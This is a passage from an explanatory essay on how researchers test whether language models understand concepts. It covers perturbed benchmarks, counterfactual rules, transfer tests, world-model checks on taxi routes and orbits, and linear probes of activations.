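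They tested four models, including BERT, which scored about 84% on the standard test. On the new items, the models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked and mostly scored far below chance when it failed. A score far below chance is more informative than one at chance, because a model that was guessing would get about half of the items right. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be consistently following some other rule.

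When McCoy and colleagues added similar items to the training data, scores on the new test rose sharply. The models may have learned more about grammar or just what the templates look like. BERT dates from 2018, so these scores don't describe current models, but the same doubt applies to any current model trained on published altered tests.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The benchmark GSM8K contains about 8,500 school-level word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new numbers change the right answer but not the method of solving the problem. Accuracy generally fell on the new versions across the 25 models tested, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of limits in the models' logical reasoning. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed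 relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of the language models, using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only eight of the 20 showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The size of the numbers also stopped mattering when the language models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic.

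This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the alterations were harmless. A score of 85 out of 100 on the original problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Comparing versions of the same problem reduces the uncertainty, but a real drop of two or three points could still go undetected. For two models, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

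In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report that the accuracy of 14 configurations of newer models fell by an average of 1.2 points when the GSM8K problems were only reworded and by 2.4 points on GSM-Symbolic.

| Model | Change from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 |
| o3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −2.2 |
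| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | −5.2 |

Most of these drops are small. A model that relied mainly on remembered answers would lose far more than two points when the numbers changed. GPT-5.1's score fell more with additional reasoning than with little, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from such changes.

Singh and colleagues also wrote their own versions, which changed the story but kept the numbers and the answer. In one, a plague that infects people became a rumour that spreads. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on average, and by 8.3 when they changed GSM-Symbolic problems in the same way. However, the researchers had discarded many of the versions on which three older models, including GPT-4o, all agreed, because they considered these too easy. They did not filter the original problems this way, so part of the drop may come from the selection.

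Some versions also required an extra step. In one problem, a shopper starts with $1,100 and has $11 left. In a variant, the shopper has 1% of the money left, which would be harder for anyone because the solver must first work out 1% of $1,100.

A smaller observation in the same study is better evidence of recall. Singh and colleagues found that the numbers had accidentally changed in some of the new versions, yet models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. Many things can lower a score, but little besides recall would explain that particular wrong answer.

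### Questions with no answer

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 altered versions and tested four models on them. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well. Every model did badly when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as to ignore the task or use the wrong operation. That result probably reflects which instructions a model obeys more than its mathematical ability.

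Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. The models reliably did this when essential information was missing, but when a problem had an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer anyway.

The same idea works for dominance, except that a missing number doesn't always matter. If A pays 3 or 1 and B pays 2 or an unknown amount, it's impossible to tell whether A dominates. If B instead pays 4 or an unknown amount, A doesn't dominate, because 4 is more than 3. A model that says the answer can't be determined whenever a number is missing will get the second question wrong, while one that applies the definition of dominance will get it right.

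### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made rule changes into a general method. They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of rules. A model with a general procedure for the task should do about as well under a changed w as under the usual one, if the two are equally difficult. They built 11 such tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

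In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8, so 5 + 6 is written 12, meaning one nine and two ones. A model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would get such sums wrong even if it could add in base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore included a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the new rule. For base 9, the model had to say which number follows a given one.

These are some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step:

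| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check under changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 and not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Draw logical conclusions from premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

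Half the openings in the chess task were legal, so guessing would score 50%, which makes GPT-4's result worse than it looks. GPT-4 could identify where the pieces started but could hardly use that information to judge whether an opening was legal.

GPT-4 failed the check on 10% of questions in base 9, too few to explain a drop of about 60 points. But the check covers only part of what addition requires. Someone who learned at school that 5 + 6 is 11 has to work the sum out again in base 9, and nobody would say they had never understood addition.

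The best evidence that familiarity mattered comes from comparing bases. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both common in computing, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 9 is no harder in principle than base 8, and base 16 has more digits than base 11.

Wu and colleagues also found that base-9 accuracy fell faster than base-10 accuracy as the numbers got longer, and suggested that GPT-4 had memorised more of the base-10 sums. This is weaker evidence, because the decline in base 9 needs no special explanation. A solver that makes independent errors at the same rate in every column and gets 38.6% of two-digit sums right should get about 15% of four-digit sums right (0.386²), and GPT-4 got 14.6%.

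With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's base-9 accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. The examples may have taught it something new or helped it apply what it already knew, but either way, the 38.6% understated what it could do with a little help. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, which would be surprising if ordinary scores reflected only memory.

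GPT-4's scores from 2023 don't show how current models handle these tasks, but the effect persisted in some small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters on problems whose premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

### Would people's scores fall too?

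Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they tested no people. A dispute over letter-string analogies shows what a human comparison can add. In a typical problem, abcd changes to abce, and the solver must change ijkl the same way, to ijkm.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on many analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and three GPT models versions of the problems that used a shuffled alphabet, and told them the new order. The models' scores fell sharply, but people's stayed high, so the altered problems were not too hard for anyone who understood the originals.

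Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems required another skill. To find the letter after next in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate a position in a list. People can do that by looking, but language models were bad at the counting involved. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

I find the reply persuasive on the narrow question of whether GPT-4 could see the analogy, 

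since a program that counts positions doesn't decide which relation to copy. It is less persuasive as a defence of GPT-4 on its own, because the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study managed without a computer.

Language models still have trouble counting long sequences. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. The median limit was 50 items, and no limit they could determine exceeded 627. Turning on extended reasoning did not raise the median. Most of these limits exceed the length of a 26-letter alphabet, so counting may be less of an obstacle for current models in the letter-string task, but it could still distort tests with longer lists.

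People also sometimes do worse when a task is altered. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only about one person in ten chooses correctly. Most people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, although the logic is the same. Few psychologists would conclude that adults don't understand the word "if", so a similar drop in a model's performance shouldn't by itself be taken to show that the model doesn't understand a concept.

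The fair comparison is between the model's drop in accuracy and people's, but the result depends on how the researcher measures the drops. Suppose a model falls from 98% to 80% and people fall from 90% to 75%. The drops are similar in percentage points, 18 for the model and 15 for people, but the model makes ten times as many errors as before, while people make two and a half times as many. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing original questions on which models and people score about the same. They should also give both groups enough time and comparable aids, such as paper for people and room to write out reasoning for models.

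### Alterations that ask for more

Some tests change what the solver has to do, so a drop in score may reflect the extra work. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a description of a simple machine, such as a program that handles proposed changes to software. In this example, a change moves to review if the tests pass and a reviewer approves it, and it then merges regardless of what happens next. In one task, the model works out what the machine does with a series of inputs. In the other, it identifies which inputs were necessary for an outcome. Here, the passing tests and the approval were both necessary for the change to reach review, but no later input affected the merge.

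DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of steps right when simulating the machine and 32.1% when naming the necessary inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% and 32.8%. Confusing instructions probably don't explain the gap, because the prompt stated the exact criterion for a necessary input.

The amount of searching is a better one. Two yes-or-no inputs at each of five steps give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories. A solver doesn't have to check them all, but it may have to consider many, while a simulation follows only one. R1's score also rises from 32.1% to 69.8% when steps where no input mattered are included.

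The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the drop. More than 94% of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning listed the necessary inputs plus some unnecessary ones. For models with extended reasoning, the figure was 75% to 84%. Holzer and colleagues interpret this as confusing possible causes with necessary ones. Random slips under a heavy load would omit necessary inputs as well as add unnecessary ones, so their interpretation seems at least partly right.

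*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reported a similar gap in questions about code. The models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but scored less than half when they first had to use what the program had already done to infer something hidden. A tester could test the inference and the prediction separately. If a model can do each alone but not both together, it has trouble combining them, and it would be misleading to say that it lacks either skill.

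For dominance, the equivalent of naming necessary causes requires very little searching. When B's payoffs in the original table are swapped (A: 3 or 1, B: 0 or 2), A no longer dominates. The tester can ask which payoffs could change to any value without affecting that verdict, and the answer is the two left-hand ones. A model that gives the right verdict but can't answer this question may not understand what its verdict depends on, since the table is too small to explain the failure.

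### When the score stays the same

A stable score supports a claim of understanding only if the model hasn't been trained on similar variants. GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so developers of later models may have trained them on it or on problems generated in the same way. Singh and colleagues therefore designed their method to produce new versions each time. When they applied it to other benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 5% on a selection of problems published in 2022 and did not fall on a set published in November 2025. This fits the idea that models have memorised more of the older benchmarks, although the two sets also test different skills.

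A score can also stay the same when a change to the task should lower it. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) tests models that suggest meaningful variable names for programs that have lost their original ones. Asjad replaced the placeholder names at random, so that the text no longer showed which parts of the program referred to the same variable. If a model works out each name by following how the program uses the variable, this should make its suggestions worse. The quality of the suggested names changed by only 0.001, compared with the models' advantage over chance of about 0.07 to 0.14.

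Memorised copies can't explain this, because Asjad used functions written after the analysis plan was fixed. The models probably got the names from something else, perhaps the operations in the code, which the scrambling left intact. Small effects could also have gone undetected.

An earlier run of the experiment failed to remove the information it was supposed to remove. Asjad had renamed the variables consistently, giving every occurrence of a name the same replacement, and a check showed that this preserved 100% of the links between occurrences. Random replacement preserved 28%, about what chance would produce.

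A tester can easily make the same mistake with a payoff table. If the tester swaps the two columns for both options, A still has the higher payoff in each column, 3 against 2 and 1 against 0, so the correct verdict stays the same. The tester must swap only one option's payoffs, so that A no longer has the higher payoff in both columns.

### What a failed invariance test rules out

A general ability to count would not depend on the punctuation between the items. In Dai and Fan's counting test, however, one leading model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did.

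The scores were still useful for comparing models. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the counting limit (on a logarithmic scale), and the format accounted for 6%, so the model that counted furthest would usually be the same in any format. But among six models of more similar ability, the figures were 39% and 30%, so a ranking based on one format would be much less reliable.

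Claiming that a model understands a concept is more like claiming that it has a general ability to count than claiming that it can count further than other models. If a model recognises dominance in a table but not in a sentence with the same payoffs, its score on tables may predict how it compares with other models on tables, but it does not justify the unqualified claim that the model understands dominance.

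### Separating the explanations

The losses version of the dominance question suits these controls because it is small and has an exact equivalent under the ordinary rule. Writing each loss as a negative payoff gives −3 or −1 for A and −2 or 0 for B. B dominates in both versions, and both require the same comparisons.

| Possible explanation for a wrong answer about losses | Control |
|---|---|
| The model didn't grasp the new rule | Ask whether a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 3 |
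| The comparisons are too hard | Give the same table as negative payoffs under the ordinary rule |
| There is too much to keep track of | Let the model write out each comparison, or ask for them one at a time |
| The wording is confusing | Try several wordings, and give them to people as well |
| The model recalls the textbook verdict | See whether it says A, and repeat with unfamiliar numbers |

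Larger problems may not have an exact equivalent, but researchers can instead vary the difficulty under both rules. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) does this for arithmetic, with base-7 and base-10 problems of one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. If a model does as well on long base-10 sums as on short base-7 ones, the difference in length shows how large the effect of the unfamiliar base is.

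Suppose a model knows that a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 3 and correctly picks B when the payoffs are negative, but says that A dominates when the same numbers are written as losses. It can compare the payoffs and knows the dominance rule. If it picks B when the losses are changed to unfamiliar numbers, it most likely recognised the prisoner's dilemma and repeated the usual verdict. If it still picks A, it probably treats larger numbers as better out of habit, a different fault that would cause mistakes in far more tables.

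## Using a concept in new settings

A model might handle every altered payoff table correctly and still fail to identify strict dominance outside a table. Transfer is the correct use of a concept in settings different from those in which it was learned or first tested. It is called near transfer when the new setting closely resembles the old one, and far transfer when it doesn't.

Suppose a student learns dominance from two-by-two tables. Applying it to a three-by-three table with new numbers is near transfer. The transfer is farther if the student has to notice, from several paragraphs about two insurance policies, that one leaves the customer with more money whether or not the house floods. The student now has to work out the payoffs, and they depend on the weather instead of a rival's choice, but the comparison is the same.

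### New compared with what?

The distance depends on what the learner has already seen. A teacher knows roughly what the class has covered, but few people outside an AI company can inspect a model's training data. The insurance question may look far from a payoff table but closely resemble hundreds of worked examples in that data. A test with new details can also be of a familiar kind, because companies sometimes train on the published part of a benchmark. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on public puzzles from a collection that researchers use to test abstract reasoning.

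Researchers have tried three ways around this. They can test one concept in so many forms that familiarity with a few won't be enough, teach a model something invented and see how else the model can use it, or train a model from scratch on data they control completely.

### One concept in many forms

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving one puzzle that involves counting doesn't show a general grasp of counting, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle. For sameness, the solver has to keep only the objects with the same shape in one puzzle, keep only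 lines that point the same way in another, and in a third, copy both halves of a grid if they match and only the left half if they don't.

Depending on the concept, people got 83% to 97% of the test grids right, and GPT-4 got 3% to 33%. Both had three attempts at each grid. But people saw the grids as pictures while GPT-4 received them as text, so the gap doesn't measure conceptual ability alone.

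Two years later, o3 got 77% right on its first attempt, against 73% for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3 and two other models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They sorted the stated rules by hand into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit.

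In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. In the text version, where numbers stand for colours, Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Renumbering them could break Claude's rule but would not affect the intended one.

o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People might also use number patterns if they had to work from the text, but nobody has tested this.

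A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the output grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This agreement makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still find the answer first and then write a rule to fit it.

The mismatch was reversed with image input. When the models could also run code, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so their low scores partly reflected errors in reading the images. Judging them by the grids alone would have underestimated how often they had found the concept.

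### More puzzles and more uses

Ten puzzles per concept is still a small sample, and all of them have been public since 2023. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight downloadable language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and much worse on sameness (36%) and counting (33%).

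The model solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread randomly across the puzzles, a 63% success rate would have produced ten out of ten in only about 1% of them. So the model applied some rules reliably and others only occasionally, and the 63% average describes neither group well.

The eight models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain some of that drop, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the count appears as stripes laid over the original grid, whereas in the old ones it was usually a separate bar. Without human scores on the new set, it's hard to tell the two explanations apart.

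*PotARCin* keeps the puzzle the same and varies how a model must use its rule. It adapts the tests of defining and using a concept that Mancoridis and colleagues had applied to haiku and game theory. After seeing the examples, a model must write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs follow it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before". On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% in the ordinary way. These three models and two others each passed all five other tests on 21% to 58% of the public puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

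Part of the fall comes from requiring five passes at once, so Beger and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when it tried each of the five uses once, and 20.2% of the time when it tried a single use five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Much of what looks like failure to carry a rule from one use to another is therefore unreliability that also appears when the model repeats the same use, at least on puzzles it has already managed once.

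They also report that when a model had written a correct program but then got another use wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This low figure is unsurprising, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. It would be more useful to know how often a model that has written a correct program gets another use wrong. The new puzzles also need a proper human comparison. Team members checked that each puzzle could be solved in the ordinary way, but nobody measured how people do on the five other uses.

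### Teaching one use and testing another

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, gives researchers control over at least one thing a model learns. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave five cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between them and known cities. An example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The training data left out known cities within 2,000 km of a coded city, so that no single example would reveal which city the code name stood for.

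They then asked kinds of questions that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. When it had to pick a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. It did both without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in its prompt.

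Another experiment used 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. Afterwards it could often write the function's definition in Python and find an input that would produce a given output. As a control, the researchers checked how often it gave the same definition when asked about a different function. Picking one of the 19 functions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

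However, the model struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It beat the control by only 6 points at composing two functions, even though the fine-tuning had included compositions of other functions. When the examples mixed two unnamed functions, it did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance.

This is good evidence of transfer from one use to another, and memorised answers can't explain it, because "City 50337" meant nothing before the experiment. But the model already knew a lot about Paris and division. It learned that a new name belonged to an existing concept, so the result doesn't show that it could acquire a concept from distances alone.

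That makes the method a good way to check which concept a model already has. A tester could invent a word, say "outranks", and fine-tune a model on yes-or-no verdicts that follow strict dominance, including tables where choosing the option with the larger total gives the wrong answer. If the model could then define "outranks" correctly and apply it to insurance policies, it would be hard to argue that the model knew dominance only as a pattern in textbook tables. A failure would be harder to interpret, since fine-tuning doesn't always work.

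### A map that isn't there

Researchers who train a model from scratch know what data it was trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of recorded taxi rides in Manhattan. The models were not given a map, but a model that had learned the street plan from the directions would be able to give directions for any trip.

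By ordinary measures, they seemed to have done so. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program tracks the state of the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, any column with room is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. It will make an illegal move only after a long sequence of moves, when it picks a full column.

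Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that check longer continuations. In the first, two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model that has the map should allow the same ones after each. In the second, the routes lead to different situations, and if a continuation is legal after only one route, the model should allow it only after that route. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with another legal one, and checked whether the model still reached the destination.

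| Trained on | Legal next turns | Same corner, same continuations | Different situations told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models gave nearly perfect directions until they had to deal with a wrong turn, which they mostly couldn't do, though a driver who knew the streets could. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

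The second test is a somewhat unfair measure of the models trained on shortest routes. They had learned to produce good turns, so they might assign almost no probability to a legal but pointless turn even if they represented the street. That objection doesn't explain their results on the first test, where the two routes end at the same place and the best way onward is the same.

The bottom row matters for claims about what such models can learn, because the architecture was the same but the training data differed. Random wandering covers streets and turns that efficient trips avoid, and the model trained on it handled detours well. It still failed the first test half the time, so good transfer to one new task did not guarantee a consistent map.

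Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in existing language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about where three people were sitting when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only .21 out of 1 on the first test.

### Orbits without gravity

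Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a law that also covers falling apples and the tides. The force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect (R² above .9999, where 1 is perfect).

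Accurate predictions of orbits can't show whether a model uses Newton's theory, because Kepler's method produces them too. The researchers therefore tested how the model generalised from a few examples. They made up 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task and looked at its answers for new orbits. If the model organised orbits by those quantities, each copy should have given similar answers for orbits that were alike in them. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for nearly identical orbits and similar answers for very different ones.

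Next, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself and used a program to find the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. On one sample of solar systems the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and four other samples each gave a different formula. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information for a learner given the right variables.

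One objection is that this comparison gave the simple method too much help. A planet's orbit around a far heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little chance of inferring that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two correct force values from each test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal their masses, and again got the wrong law.

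Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in the design. The original model had to treat each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it began with no information about which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, a transformer that could see 100 past positions came to represent the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. One that could see only two past positions represented the force instead, and it predicted orbits less well. Their problem was simpler, with a single sun of fixed mass, and they read both quantities from the models' internals, which raises separate questions. Still, the results suggest that a model without Newton's law may have a general rule that works only for orbits.

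Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and asked them to predict the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet and its sun but did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law certainly appears many times in the models' training text, so it is more likely that they didn't recognise that it applied.

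### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

Research mathematics offers a kind of novelty that benchmarks cannot. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and decades of work lowered the exponent to just above 2.37, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, that an unreleased model had found. Shpilka (2026) soon wrote up the result independently in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released the model's proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

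The proof did not exist before, so the model can't have recalled it. The model also couldn't have picked up the answer from what experts expected, because they had long conjectured an exponent of 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In her Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell discussed a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answers. The model could not have relied on such cues, because nobody knew the answer.

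The model may still have recalled many of the parts, as human mathematicians do. But it can't have recalled the whole argument, which works only if the model used the concepts in it correctly wherever the proof depends on them. For example, a lower bound is a claim that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps. A model that confused this with "the best method found so far" could have produced the October result but not the November one.

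In the proof, the model also applied a concept from one problem to another. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model first proved a new lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different, then used it to reach the result about matrices. That bound solved a problem open since the 1970s, which two outside mathematicians had to point out. This looks like far transfer, although judging how far would require knowing the training data.

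A proof has two weaknesses as evidence that a model understands a particular concept, such as lower bounds. It is a published success, and without the failed attempts, no one can calculate how reliably the model uses the concept. It also shows the model using the concept in only one line of argument. A tester could give the same model flawed lower-bound proofs and ask it to find the mistakes, or ask it whether fifty years without a faster method proves that none exists. Outsiders can't run these tests while the model is unreleased.

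### Whether failures elsewhere count

The theorem about lists is hard to compare with the 36% that Qwen3.5-27B scored on sameness puzzles. Both are about whether things are the same, but they come from different models, and the puzzles also require a solver to find shapes in rows of numbers. Even if one model had produced both results, the low score wouldn't invalidate the proof. It would show that the model's ability to reason about sameness didn't extend to grids, or that it couldn't read the grids.

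The more directly a failure involves a concept, the more it counts against the claim that a model understands that concept. A model that misjudges rhymes is no less likely to understand lower bounds, but there is reason to doubt its understanding if it proves one lower bound and then accepts "nobody has found a faster way" as a proof of another. Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. If she is right, a failure may be weaker evidence of misunderstanding in a model than in a student.

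People also transfer concepts poorly. Wason's card experiment showed that most adults can apply an "if" rule to underage drinkers but not to letters and numbers. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once, then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim weak rays at the tumour from many directions. Most people missed the connection until the experimenters told them that the story might help. Most of them then solved the problem, which shows that they had understood the story but hadn't thought to use it.

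A hint is therefore a useful control for models too, for example when a model recognises dominance in tables but recommends the worse of the two insurance policies.

| What the tester adds | If the model now succeeds, the likely problem was |
|---|---|
| "Check whether one policy strictly dominates the other" | It didn't notice that the concept applied |
| A list of what each policy leaves the customer with, flood or no flood | It couldn't extract the payoffs from the prose |
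| The same figures in a payoff table | It can apply the concept only in a familiar format |

In the last case the model has a narrower concept, something like "larger in every column of a table", which still differs from having no concept. A model with this narrower concept should pass the earlier swap tests on tables of any size and fail predictably when the information isn't in a table, whereas a model that relies on unrelated shortcuts will also fail unpredictably on tables.

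The two kinds of orbit model differ in the same way. The kind that fitted ellipses had a rule with a limited range. Kepler's rule was limited too, but he still understood something about planets. The other kind implied a different law of gravity for every sample, so it showed no sign of having even a limited law of force.

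## Looking for the concept inside the model

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to infer from its mistakes whether it compares payoffs column by column or adds them up. But a language model is a computer program, so researchers can record the numbers it calculates while producing an answer and look for the comparison there. They can also change those numbers and see how this affects the answer.

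A model processes text in layers. In each layer, it turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. Othello-GPT, a small, closely studied network, has 512 activations for each position in the text, and large language models have thousands.

### Reading a property from activations

The simplest tool for finding a concept in the activations is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on many inputs, label each input by whether it has some property, and fit one weight to each activation. The probe then calculates

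score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "present" and a negative one "absent". The researchers then try the probe on new inputs.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. For instance, a probe might detect from the activations whether a question has British or American spelling, even if spelling never affects the model's verdict on dominance.

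The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property. Suppose the activations encode the four payoffs of a two-by-two table but not yet any comparison between them. Let d₁ be A's payoff minus B's in the left column, and d₂ the same difference in the right column. A strictly dominates B when both differences are positive. No linear probe can express this condition exactly, because it only checks whether a weighted sum passes a threshold.

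It can come close, though. If each lead is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, a probe that outputs "dominates" whenever d₁ + d₂ exceeds about 6.7 will be right about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "no". A researcher could easily report that the model represents dominance when the probe had detected only totals. Pairing tables with the same total lead can catch this error. For example, A might lead by 4 in both columns of one table, and lead by 9 and trail by 1 in the other. A probe that relies on totals will classify both tables the same way.

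### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The activations identify the word the model is processing, so a probe could memorise the usual label for each word.

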